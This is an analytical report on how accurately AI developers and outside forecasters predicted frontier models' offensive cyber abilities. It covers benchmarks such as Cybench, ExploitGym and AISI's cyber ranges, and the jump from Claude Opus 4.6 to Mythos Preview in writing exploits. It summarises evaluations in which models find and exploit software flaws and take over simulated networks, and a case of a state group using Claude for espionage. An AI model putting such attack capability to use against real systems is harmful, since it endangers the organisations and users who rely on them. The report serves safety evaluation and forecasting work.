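# How well AI developers forecast progress in dangerous offensive capabilities

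## What is being forecast and how a forecast is judged

Companies that build advanced AI models try to predict when those models will be able to do serious harm, so that safeguards are ready in time. Much of that effort goes into offensive cyber capability, which is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, either on its own or when used by a person. Defenders are unprepared if the capability arrives sooner than forecast. If it arrives later, the developer has spent money on a danger that has not yet come, lost credibility, and may have held back a model that defenders could have used.

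These expectations could be tested against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, largely because of its skill at attacking software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated takeover of a company network, and it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

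People then disagreed about whether Anthropic should have expected Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the abilities "have emerged very quickly" and that the company had not explicitly trained the model to have them. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee that June, Meserole (2026) argued that the same abilities "should not have come as a surprise". The two statements do not quite contradict each other, since people can be right about a trend for years and still misjudge the month in which an ability will arrive. Settling the disagreement requires knowing what anyone had predicted, and about which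 ability.

### The abilities and the tests

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, such as a line of code that could let an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack, for example by working out the input that uses that line to run the attacker's own code. An attacker needs both. In its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warned against conflating the two.

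An experiment from early 2026 shows how much better a model can be at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, search the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. It found 22 in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. The researchers then gave the model the bugs it had found and told it to write working attacks. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections. A forecast of "cyber capability" at that time would have had to specify whether it meant finding vulnerabilities or exploiting them.

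A real intrusion also requires many successive steps. The attacker gains access to one machine and moves from there to others, and a failure at any point can end the attempt. A model that does well on single exercises may still fail to carry out an attack of thirty steps.

Testers measure each of these abilities with a different kind of test. The simplest is the capture-the-flag task, a staged hacking exercise in which the model proves success by retrieving a hidden string. For example, a small practice website might have one deliberate flaw and a password-like string in a file that no visitor should be able to open. A model that produces the string has got past the flaw. These tasks are easy to grade but artificial. As the Frontier Model Forum noted in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the model has an explicit target, which a real attacker may not, and its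 training data may have included published solutions.

Exploit benchmarks start from a weakness that somebody has already found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two. ExploitBench consists of 41 repaired vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and the later fix, and a program checks its attack for 16 capabilities, ranked in steps up to free control over the engine. ExploitGym covers 898 vulnerabilities in a wider range of software, allows two hours for each, and gives no partial credit. This difference matters to forecasters because a model family can improve for a year on an all-or-nothing test while its score stays near zero, and then seem to leap. A test with partial credit would have shown some of the earlier improvement.

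To test whether a model can carry out a long attack, testers build a simulated network called a cyber range and count how many steps of the attack the model completes. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

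A cyber time horizon is the length of cyber task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. This puts many tasks on one scale. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then used each model's successes and failures to calculate the length of task the model could complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task.

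Because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, forecasters usually give the doubling time, the time in which the horizon doubles. If the horizon today is H and the doubling time is d months, then after t months it will be

H × 2^(t/d).

AISI estimated d at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower rate gives a horizon of about 45 minutes after one year and roughly two hours after two. The faster rate gives about 94 minutes and roughly nine hours. A modest disagreement about d therefore leads to a large one about what a model will be able to do, and when. AISI says its fitted curve "is not a future prediction", but others have extended such curves.

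### Ceilings, floors and actual harm

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. This can happen below 100% because some problems are faulty. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 old vulnerabilities, were described too vaguely to be solved as intended, and treated 95% as the maximum score. A forecast of 90% on a test with that maximum can be at most five points too low, however strong the next model is.

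AISI's time horizons have the same problem. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Harder tests are slow to build. AISI took five months to design, build and secure its range "Zero Energy", and a model solved it the first time it was used, as The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

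The token limit is one part of elicitation, the effort testers make (through tools, prompts and computing budget) to bring out the most a model can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, forty times the limit in its time-horizon tests, and expects scores would keep rising beyond that. Developers also elicit in different ways, which the Frontier Model Forum says makes their results hard to compare. A forecast for a small computing budget and a result from a large one therefore concern different quantities, and part of an apparent surprise may come from a change in the testers' effort.

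Forecasting test scores is different from forecasting harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a barrier on a credible path to harm, and that how much it weakens the barrier depends on what the attacker already has. A state agency with skilled staff may gain little from a model that would greatly improve a novice's chances. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in, in every completed run. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading this as proof that AI can reliably compromise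 any hardened organisation.

### Four kinds of statement and their scores

People use "forecast" to mean at least four things: a number for a specific date, a probability that a threshold will be crossed, a general warning without a date, and an assessment of a model that already exists.

A forecast is easiest to check when it gives a number and a date. Meserole's testimony cites one from early 2025, when Govind Pimpale and three colleagues predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The signed error is the result minus the forecast. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, an error of −7 points, so the forecast was too high. But Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos Preview in April, an error of +6 points, so the forecast was too low if April still counts as "early 2026". Errors in percentage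 points also look small near the top of a scale. The forecast implied that the best model would fail on 13% of tasks, and Mythos Preview failed on 7%, just over half as many.

The same gap can be stated in time. One finds the date at which the forecast line would have reached the observed result, and counts how many months before that date the result came. For a time horizon the sum is short:

months early = d × log₂(observed horizon ÷ forecast horizon).

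How early a model arrived depends on the trend line it is compared with. A model whose horizon is four times the forecast is two doublings ahead, which means it is 9.4 months early if the doubling time is 4.7 months and 16 months early if it is 8 months. Epoch AI, for example, used the trend since early 2025 when it put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead on its Cyber-ECI, an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale.

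Careful forecasters add an interval, such as a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the result. To score it, one checks whether the result fell inside. A single hit proves little, because anybody can hit with a wide enough range, but over many forecasts about nine in ten results should fall within the 90% intervals. Some ranges in this literature express uncertainty about past events and were not forecasts. Epoch AI's estimate of a 7-month lead, for example, has a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

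A probability needs an event that either happens or does not by a fixed day. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Suppose two people forecast whether any model will complete a certain cyber range by the end of June, and one does:

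Forecaster A said 10%: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
Forecaster B said 60%: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. If no model had completed the range, A would have scored 0.01 and B 0.36. The rule rewards honesty because a person who believes the chance is q but announces p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. As with intervals, it takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck.

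In practice, the difficulty is mostly in defining the event. The thresholds in companies' safety policies use phrases such as "significantly enhance", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed one. Dates can be just as vague. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Zero Energy was initially expected to remain unsolved until next year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. AISI announced the solution on December 1, 2026, so the expectation was too slow by about a month if "next year" meant January, or by a year if it meant the following December. Cheng and colleagues gave a specific window in May 2026, writing that "Mythos-level models will become widely available in the next 6-12 months", but they defined neither "Mythos-level" nor "widely available",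 so two fair judges could score the forecast differently.

General warnings cannot be scored because they give no date. In March 2026 Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that the gap between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was unlikely to "last very long". Mythos Preview narrowed it dramatically a month later, so the statement now looks prescient, but it would have looked nearly as good if the change had taken two years. Reassurances can be undated too. Anthropic's researchers measured how much simulated money their models could steal from smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency, and found the sum doubling every 1.1 months. They expected the trend "to plateau eventually". The doubling time has since fallen to 0.7 months, which does not contradict the forecast because "eventually" sets no deadline. An undated warning may be sincere, and useful to a defender deciding where to look,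 but it is not evidence that the forecasters knew when the change would come.

An assessment of an existing model is a measurement, though people often treat it as a prediction of what the model will do once the public has it. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the developer's tests of the model at release. An assessment can be wrong, usually by being too low, and it is scored by testing the same model again with better elicitation. AISI at first found that Mythos Preview could not complete a range called "Cooling Tower", and a newer version of Mythos Preview later did. The later result reflects an improvement in the model, so it does not show that the earlier finding was wrong.

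### Who forecasts, and who can check

Developers know their unreleased models and training plans, so their forecasts are the best informed but also the hardest to check. When a company says after the event that it expected a result, outsiders cannot see the forecast's wording or date, or how many of the company's other expectations proved wrong. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is a small example. The institute made it internally in February 2026 and published it only after two new models had outpaced it. AISI was open about this, but a less candid organization could have said nothing. At Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of vulnerabilities they could not yet disclose, so that readers can later verify what the company held and when. A developer could do the same with its forecasts, provided that it eventually revealed all of them and not just the accurate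 ones.

Developers' staff also make personal forecasts, which do not bind the company. Government evaluators such as AISI test some models before release, while outside forecasters work mostly from public information. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a self-described rough note by an independent researcher, estimated that cyber horizons were doubling about every 5 months and that the best models could do 6-minute tasks half the time. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, later tested models against ten professional security experts and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both estimates describe a trend and become forecasts for a particular date only when someone extrapolates from them. Peters's figures, for instance, imply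 a horizon of about 32 minutes by July 2026.

There are three competing views of the 2026 record. Meserole argues that the new abilities continued a visible trend, for which the industry had been preparing. Others hold that developers knew the direction of progress but underestimated its speed. Sceptics reply that the harm has fallen short of the predictions. They point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and no catastrophe followed.

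## The view that developers saw it coming

Meserole made the fullest case for this view on June 4, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Meserole acknowledged that the new models were highly capable. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish every task in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one of AISI's cyber ranges. But Meserole argued that anyone who had followed two series of public results would have expected models about this good at about this time.

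One series, the SWE-bench Verified forecast of 87% already described, concerns programming. Meserole called that forecast "largely on point" and considered Mythos Preview's 93% only slightly higher than projected. The testimony doesn't explain how coding scores relate to attacks on computers, but the connection is easy to see. An exploit is a program, finding a flaw in code requires reading it closely, and an attack of many steps takes the same persistence as a long programming job. Anthropic had published a version of this argument the previous autumn in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), which describes Claude's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as a by-product of making generally useful assistants. If that is right, a forecast of coding skill is also an indirect forecast of hacking skill.

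The other series consists of vulnerabilities that AI systems found in real software. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in the database program SQLite during a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the spring of 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to find 15 zero-days, which are weaknesses unknown to the software's makers. That August, Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found about 20 more. Meserole concluded that finding serious vulnerabilities at scale was the next step in a trend nearly two years long, and argued that if policymakers and the public were unprepared, it was because few of them had been following that trend.

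The companies had also acted as if they expected something like this. They founded the Frontier Model Forum almost three years before the testimony, and through it they set up a private channel for sharing information about threats and spent more than $10 million on security research and evaluations. In February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, the Forum reported that every member firm had published a safety policy that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

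Meserole could have strengthened the case with scores from Cybench, which tests hacking directly. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% by the start of October, and Mythos Preview solved them all the following April. Anyone who saw the first two scores in October 2025 could have guessed that a model would solve every task within a year.

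### What the companies warned of, and when

In mid-2025, Google warned that its models might reach a dangerous level of cyber capability within months. Its safety policy sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, each with a lower alert threshold. A model that passes the alert threshold may reach the level itself before the next round of tests, so the alert works as a forecast. In the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. The model had solved 6 of 12 challenges pitched at an experienced professional. Google thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach the level, which it then defined as cutting the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. It began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

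Google released no such model in the next few months. Its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of the 12 challenges but none of a new set of 13 from start to finish. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from November, puts the model above the alert threshold but below the level. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the same position early in 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents. How badly the forecast did depends on what Google meant by "possible". The Brier score is 0.04 if it meant a 20% chance and 0.64 if it meant 80%. Google had also rewritten the definition of the level in the meantime to require additional expected harm "at severe scale", so the event it warned of differs slightly from the one it later ruled out.

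In the October 3, 2025 post that called hacking skill a by-product, Anthropic described an "inflection point" for AI in cybersecurity and warned that progress "could become quite fast". The post also reports that a small team had trained Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch vulnerabilities and had deliberately left out advanced exploitation, which mainly helps attackers. Six months later, Anthropic had a model that was very good at exploitation anyway. Anthropic was right about the direction and speed of progress, but it gave no date and said only that fast progress was possible.

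Anthropic returned to the subject on November 13 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), after catching a state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. The report cites evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. Anthropic said it had predicted that these capabilities would keep growing, but that how quickly they had grown at scale stood out. So even before Mythos Preview, a developer that had the direction right found the pace notable. The doubling is hard to use as a forecast because it probably refers to the Cybench scores, which the October post also describes as having doubled in six months, and a score of 76.5% cannot double again.

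OpenAI's warnings were the most specific. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards for models that reach the "High" level, one step below "Critical". On November 18, 2025, in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its new coding model was below High in cybersecurity but that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), posted on December 10, it gave the scores behind this forecast, which had risen on capture-the-flag tasks from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said that it was now planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'". On December 18 it released GPT-5.2-Codex, which was also below High, and repeated its forecast word for word in the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). On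 February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

That was 79 days after the first statement and eight weeks after the December post, which can fairly be called "the near future". According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI had already issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025 and released a model rated High in July. Axios also noted that the December warning gave no date for the first model rated High for cyber risk.

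This success is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI both made the forecast and judged whether it came true. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, and that it was applying the safeguards because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less guarded and posted that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, but the last step was small. Its capture-the-flag score matched that of GPT-5.2-Codex, and it scored 90% against 87% on a test of attacks on web applications. If the bar for consistency had been slightly lower, December's GPT-5.2-Codex might have been the first High model.

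OpenAI also described the High level in two ways. In the system cards, a High model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In the December post, a model only has to be able to "meaningfully assist" with a complex and stealthy intrusion. A company that warns of its next model may also already have an early version of it, in which case the warning is closer to an announcement than a forecast.

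The 76% also needs some care, because Irregular, an outside firm that tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for the same system card, found it about as good at attacking as GPT-5, or slightly worse. It solved none of six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. Irregular had little time to try compaction, a technique that lets the model keep going after it has filled its working memory, and OpenAI attributed much of the improvement it saw to longer work of this kind. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the ability to work for extended periods drove the warning. The headlines omitted Matin's further comment that defenders would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

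Anthropic's last warnings before it announced Mythos Preview were private. On March 29, 2026, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* reported that the company was telling senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished post in which Anthropic said the model was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and that it expected a wave of similar models to follow. Anthropic already had the model by then, so it was assessing Mythos itself and forecasting only what other developers would build and what attackers would do. The Axios report shows that some officials knew about Mythos Preview at least nine days before the announcement, but it does not show that anyone had foreseen the model a year, or even three months, earlier.

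### A forecast with dates

Some people outside the companies did predict when the capability would arrive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by a team that included a former OpenAI researcher, is a detailed scenario of AI progress, meant as a best guess at what would happen. In the scenario, a fictional company finishes a model called Agent-1 in late 2025, and the training environments that teach the model to write code and browse the web "also make it a good hacker".

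A year later, Anthropic's researchers gave much the same explanation for Mythos Preview's capabilities, attributing them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) pointed out the similarity within days. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the scenario's timelines but had thought the scenario far-fetched, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the scenario's accuracy.

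On the public evidence, the scenario's date was somewhat early. AI Futures graded its own predictions at the start of 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI was very strong at helping people hack, but that it was unclear how well models hacked on their own. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview answered much of that question in April.

In a supplement, *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted Cybench scores for the best model inside any leading company, with up to ten attempts per task and at no more than the cost of human experts. Dean also predicted a "hacking horizon", the length of hacking task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need.

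| December of | Cybench score | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (estimate) | 40% | 10 minutes |
| 2025 (forecast) | 80% | 50 minutes |
| 2026 (forecast) | 100% | 5 hours |

The Cybench forecast for December 2025 was close. Sonnet 4.5 had reached 76.5% by October 3, almost three months early. The comparison is rough because Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks and Dean set a limit on cost. The forecast for December 2026 underestimated the pace of progress. Mythos Preview completed every task by April 7, about eight months early, when a straight line between the two December forecasts would have put the best score at roughly 87%.

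The horizons cannot be checked as directly, because AISI times individual experts rather than teams of five and uses an 80% success rate. Growth rates are easier to compare. Going from 10 minutes to 50 in a year means doubling every 5.2 months, and going from 50 minutes to 5 hours in a year means doubling every 4.6 months. Both are closer to the later estimates from AISI (4.7 months) and Lyptus Research (5.7 months) than AISI's first estimate of 8 months was.

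Dean made the forecast with fairly simple methods, fitting an S-shaped curve to past Cybench scores and then converting the scores into task length. For the conversion, Dean assumed that real hacking takes about five times as long as a competition puzzle, since the puzzles are well specified and certain to have a solution. Dean gave no uncertainty intervals, so nobody can tell how much of the accuracy was luck. The steeper part of the forecast, with horizons of 24 hours by April 2027 and 400 hours by August 2027, cannot be checked yet.

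All this supports Meserole's view. If outsiders working largely from public benchmarks could come this close a year ahead, the developers, who knew more, had little excuse for being surprised. But the fact that developers could have expected this progress is little evidence that they did.

### Weak points in the argument

Meserole's coding series is a poor guide to progress in hacking, as the *AI 2027* forecasts show, since they covered both. *AI 2027* predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, and AI Futures called this progress "surprisingly slow". Cybench scores were roughly on schedule over the same year and far ahead of it by the next spring. Someone using the coding benchmark to predict hacking at the end of 2025 would have expected too little progress.

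Some professional forecasters did slow their expectations in this way. During 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, set later dates for an AI that codes better than any human. Kokotajlo did so partly because progress had been a little slower than expected. In April 2026, as FutureSearch recounted, both moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half. These forecasts were about coding, but if hacking ability is a by-product of coding ability, they were also the ones to consult about hacking.

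Even on the coding benchmark, the forecast matched the results less closely than it appears to. Mythos Preview scored about 13 points higher than the leading models of a few months earlier, a much faster rise than the 27 points a year the forecast implied.

The run of AI-found vulnerabilities is more relevant, but it covers only discovery. Anthropic's Firefox experiment had shown that a model can be good at finding flaws and still almost unable to write working attacks, and a reader could not have predicted from Meserole's list when that second ability would arrive. The counts also do not form a usable trend line, because the earlier ones (one flaw, then 15, then about 20) came from different teams searching different software with different budgets. Mythos Preview's count was in the thousands, according to FutureSearch, far off any line through the earlier numbers. Some of that difference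 must come from how hard Anthropic looked, so the counts cannot establish either a jump or a steady trend.

An outside comparison points to rapid change. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared AI agents of April 2026 with human participants. In an earlier RAND study, people with help from 2025 language models did not do significantly better at offensive tasks and almost never solved the harder ones. The April 2026 agents put such abilities within reach of people without special expertise. Results from only two points in time cannot show whether progress was sudden or fast but steady, and success rates can rise suddenly when a steadily improving skill reaches the level a task requires. Still, a policymaker who had read the earlier study would have had good reason to be surprised.

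The "on trend" finding is convenient for the Forum's members because it suggests that the companies had the situation under control, and it fits the testimony's advice to build on existing voluntary channels before creating new institutions. Meserole stated that the Forum does not lobby and declined to recommend specific policies. The results in the testimony come from published work that anyone can look up, so if the Forum's position influenced the testimony, it affected which trend lines were included.

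People who hold this view also do not all describe the models in the same way. Anthropic, in its draft that leaked in March, placed Mythos far ahead of any other model, while Meserole placed it slightly above a projection. Anthropic had a reason to stress the leap because it had a product to introduce. Epoch AI, which belongs to neither side, put Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend.

The larger difficulty is that a forecast can get the direction right and still fit almost any date. Google named a period, but the level of capability it warned of did not arrive within it. OpenAI said "the near future" and then decided for itself when that had come. Anthropic named no period. None of the three told the public before 2026 that a model able to take over a simulated company network would exist by that spring. Well-informed readers of the same evidence could remain unalarmed. Axios' *AI models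 are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025), published on December 16, quoted Irregular on the "growing evidence" of offensive skill and reported that an AI agent had beaten nine of ten human researchers at finding bugs in a Stanford network, but it judged fully autonomous attacks to be "out of reach". Less than four months later, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range, though nobody was defending the network.

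### Whether preparation needs a date

A supporter of Meserole's view can accept most of this and reply that a company can prepare without knowing the date. OpenAI's December rule is the best example. A developer that assumes every new model might be dangerous tests each one before release and has the safeguards ready. If it gets the date wrong, the only consequence is that the safeguards sit unused for a while. OpenAI announced in December that it would soon offer vetted defenders wider access to its models, and it opened that programme on February 5, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

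None of the three developers had to know in advance which month the abilities would emerge. Google's alert came too early, which led to some extra testing and some safeguards built before they were needed. Anthropic was still able to limit Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, however quickly the abilities emerged.

This is a good reply on the developers' behalf, because a developer controls the release and can wait if the safeguards are not ready. A water utility or a hospital has no such choice. Suppose it needs a year to replace its oldest software. Anthropic's October warning came six months before Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's December post came less than four months before it, so an operator that acted at once on either would still not have finished in time. It would have needed to hear in the spring of 2025 that the danger was a year away. *AI 2027* said something close to that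 at the time, but few utilities base their budgets on a scenario.

When a developer plans as though each new model could be High, outsiders also can no longer tell from the standing warning which release should change their plans. A warning needs to specify which capability is improving, because finding weaknesses and exploiting them call for different precautions. A software maintainer who believed in March 2026 that models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them had reason to think there was still time to fix the flaws first.

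## The view that the jump outran developers' expectations

Anthropic's own statements could have led a software maintainer to believe in March 2026 that models were still poor at exploitation. On March 6, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better" at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage. They expected the advantage to be temporary and urged developers to use the time to make their software safer. Thirty-two days later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could exploit vulnerabilities as well as find and fix them.

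The case that developers underestimated the jump usually starts from this contrast, which Anthropic drew first. In the April 7 post on Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues quoted the March sentence to show how quickly the new abilities had emerged. All five people who wrote the March post also co-wrote the April one. Wiblin (2026) stated the view most plainly in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a podcast episode recorded two days after the announcement: people had known something like this was coming but had expected it to take years, and it took a few months. That describes the expectations of people who follow AI closely, but it is harder to establish what the developers themselves expected.

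### How big the jump was

Anthropic repeated its Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview. The new model produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic says the formal version of the test had 250 trials, which would make the success rate 72%, the figure Wiblin gives.

Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different one. Across this test and a second version without those two bugs, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one. So the count of 181 mainly shows how reliably Mythos Preview identified and exploited the weakest points. As in the earlier experiment, the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

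The size of the jump depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known vulnerabilities, one attempt each | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym: working exploits for 898 vulnerabilities | 15 | 157 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitBench: vulnerabilities exploited for full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| Open-source programs: complete hijacks from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |

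The improvement on CyberGym was good but unremarkable. But successes rose about tenfold on ExploitGym and about ninetyfold on Firefox. Most of the surprise was therefore in exploit development, where the earlier model had scored close to zero.

ExploitGym and ExploitBench would have helped a forecaster in March, but neither was available yet. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced the model. Later runs of ExploitBench on older models show that Opus 4.6 had begun to make partial progress on exploits inside the browser engine's inner defences, which earlier models had not done. This result would have given forecasters a warning, but only one model generation ahead.

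### What the March post was worth as a forecast

Ben Asher and colleagues were right that the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them would not last, and they added that Anthropic would have to consider further safeguards once a model closed it. But they gave no date and did not estimate how good the next model would be. Their post would have looked sensible whether that model succeeded in 5% of attempts or in 72%, as it did, so nobody can calculate how far the result exceeded Anthropic's expectation.

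The post's date is a bigger problem. According to the system card, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, ten days before the March post. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the post, was testing the model that month. The post does not mention the model and refers only to "future language models" that might break through the barrier.

The team may not yet have tried Mythos Preview on the Firefox bugs, but at least some of the authors probably already knew that exploitation was improving quickly. If so, their statement about the gap was partly a cautious description of something they had seen. This also weakens the argument that the jump surprised Anthropic. If the authors knew about the new model on March 6, the two posts differ because they describe different models, one public and one not, and the difference is weak evidence of what the team had expected.

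The team's choice of tests is better evidence. In late 2025 they noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym (presumably with repeated attempts, given the single-attempt scores above). For a harder test, they collected past vulnerabilities from Firefox, one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them, and the team wrote that they "were surprised". They suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so they moved on to vulnerabilities nobody had found yet.

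That admission of surprise came a month before the Mythos announcement and concerned the previous model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, the ability Anthropic was supposed to understand best. There was a similar surprise with exploitation. The team turned the Firefox bugs into an exploit test on which Opus 4.6 scored almost zero, and the next model succeeded most of the time. By April, Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of the company's cyber tests. People who design a test implicitly forecast how long it will stay difficult, and here they seem to have overestimated twice in about six months. This inference is not certain, because good tests take months to build and a team can expect to outgrow one without having a replacement ready.

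Anthropic's handling of the release also looks improvised. Its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The company decided to do so after seeing its test results, so it settled on a restricted release within six weeks of giving the model to staff. Bloomberg's *An AI So Powerful Anthropic Kept It From the Public* (2026) also reports that Anthropic withheld the model after realising how powerful it was. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without making the model generally available. If it had expected such a model that spring, it would more likely have had a rule for it.

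### What staff said on first use

Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, about 15 people who test the company's models for dangerous abilities. "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different," Graham told Bloomberg, as quoted in Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*. Bloomberg also reports that Carlini first tried Mythos on a laptop between events at a wedding in Bali and was "staggered" by it. The opening of Bloomberg's account appears in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. Wiblin quotes Carlini as having found more bugs in a couple of weeks with Mythos than in "the rest of my life combined".

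These remarks describe people recognising an ability after Anthropic had trained at least an early version of the model, though people often cite them as evidence that the model exceeded expectations. Graham's "different" compares Mythos Preview with earlier models, not with a prediction, and someone who had correctly predicted both the result and its timing could have said the same thing. We would need to know what Graham expected in January to show that a prediction failed, and no public record of that seems to exist.

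Carlini's comparison measures a researcher's output with a new tool, so it depends partly on how many copies of the model were running and for how long. Large bug counts were not new, either. By early March, Anthropic had already used Claude to find more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software.

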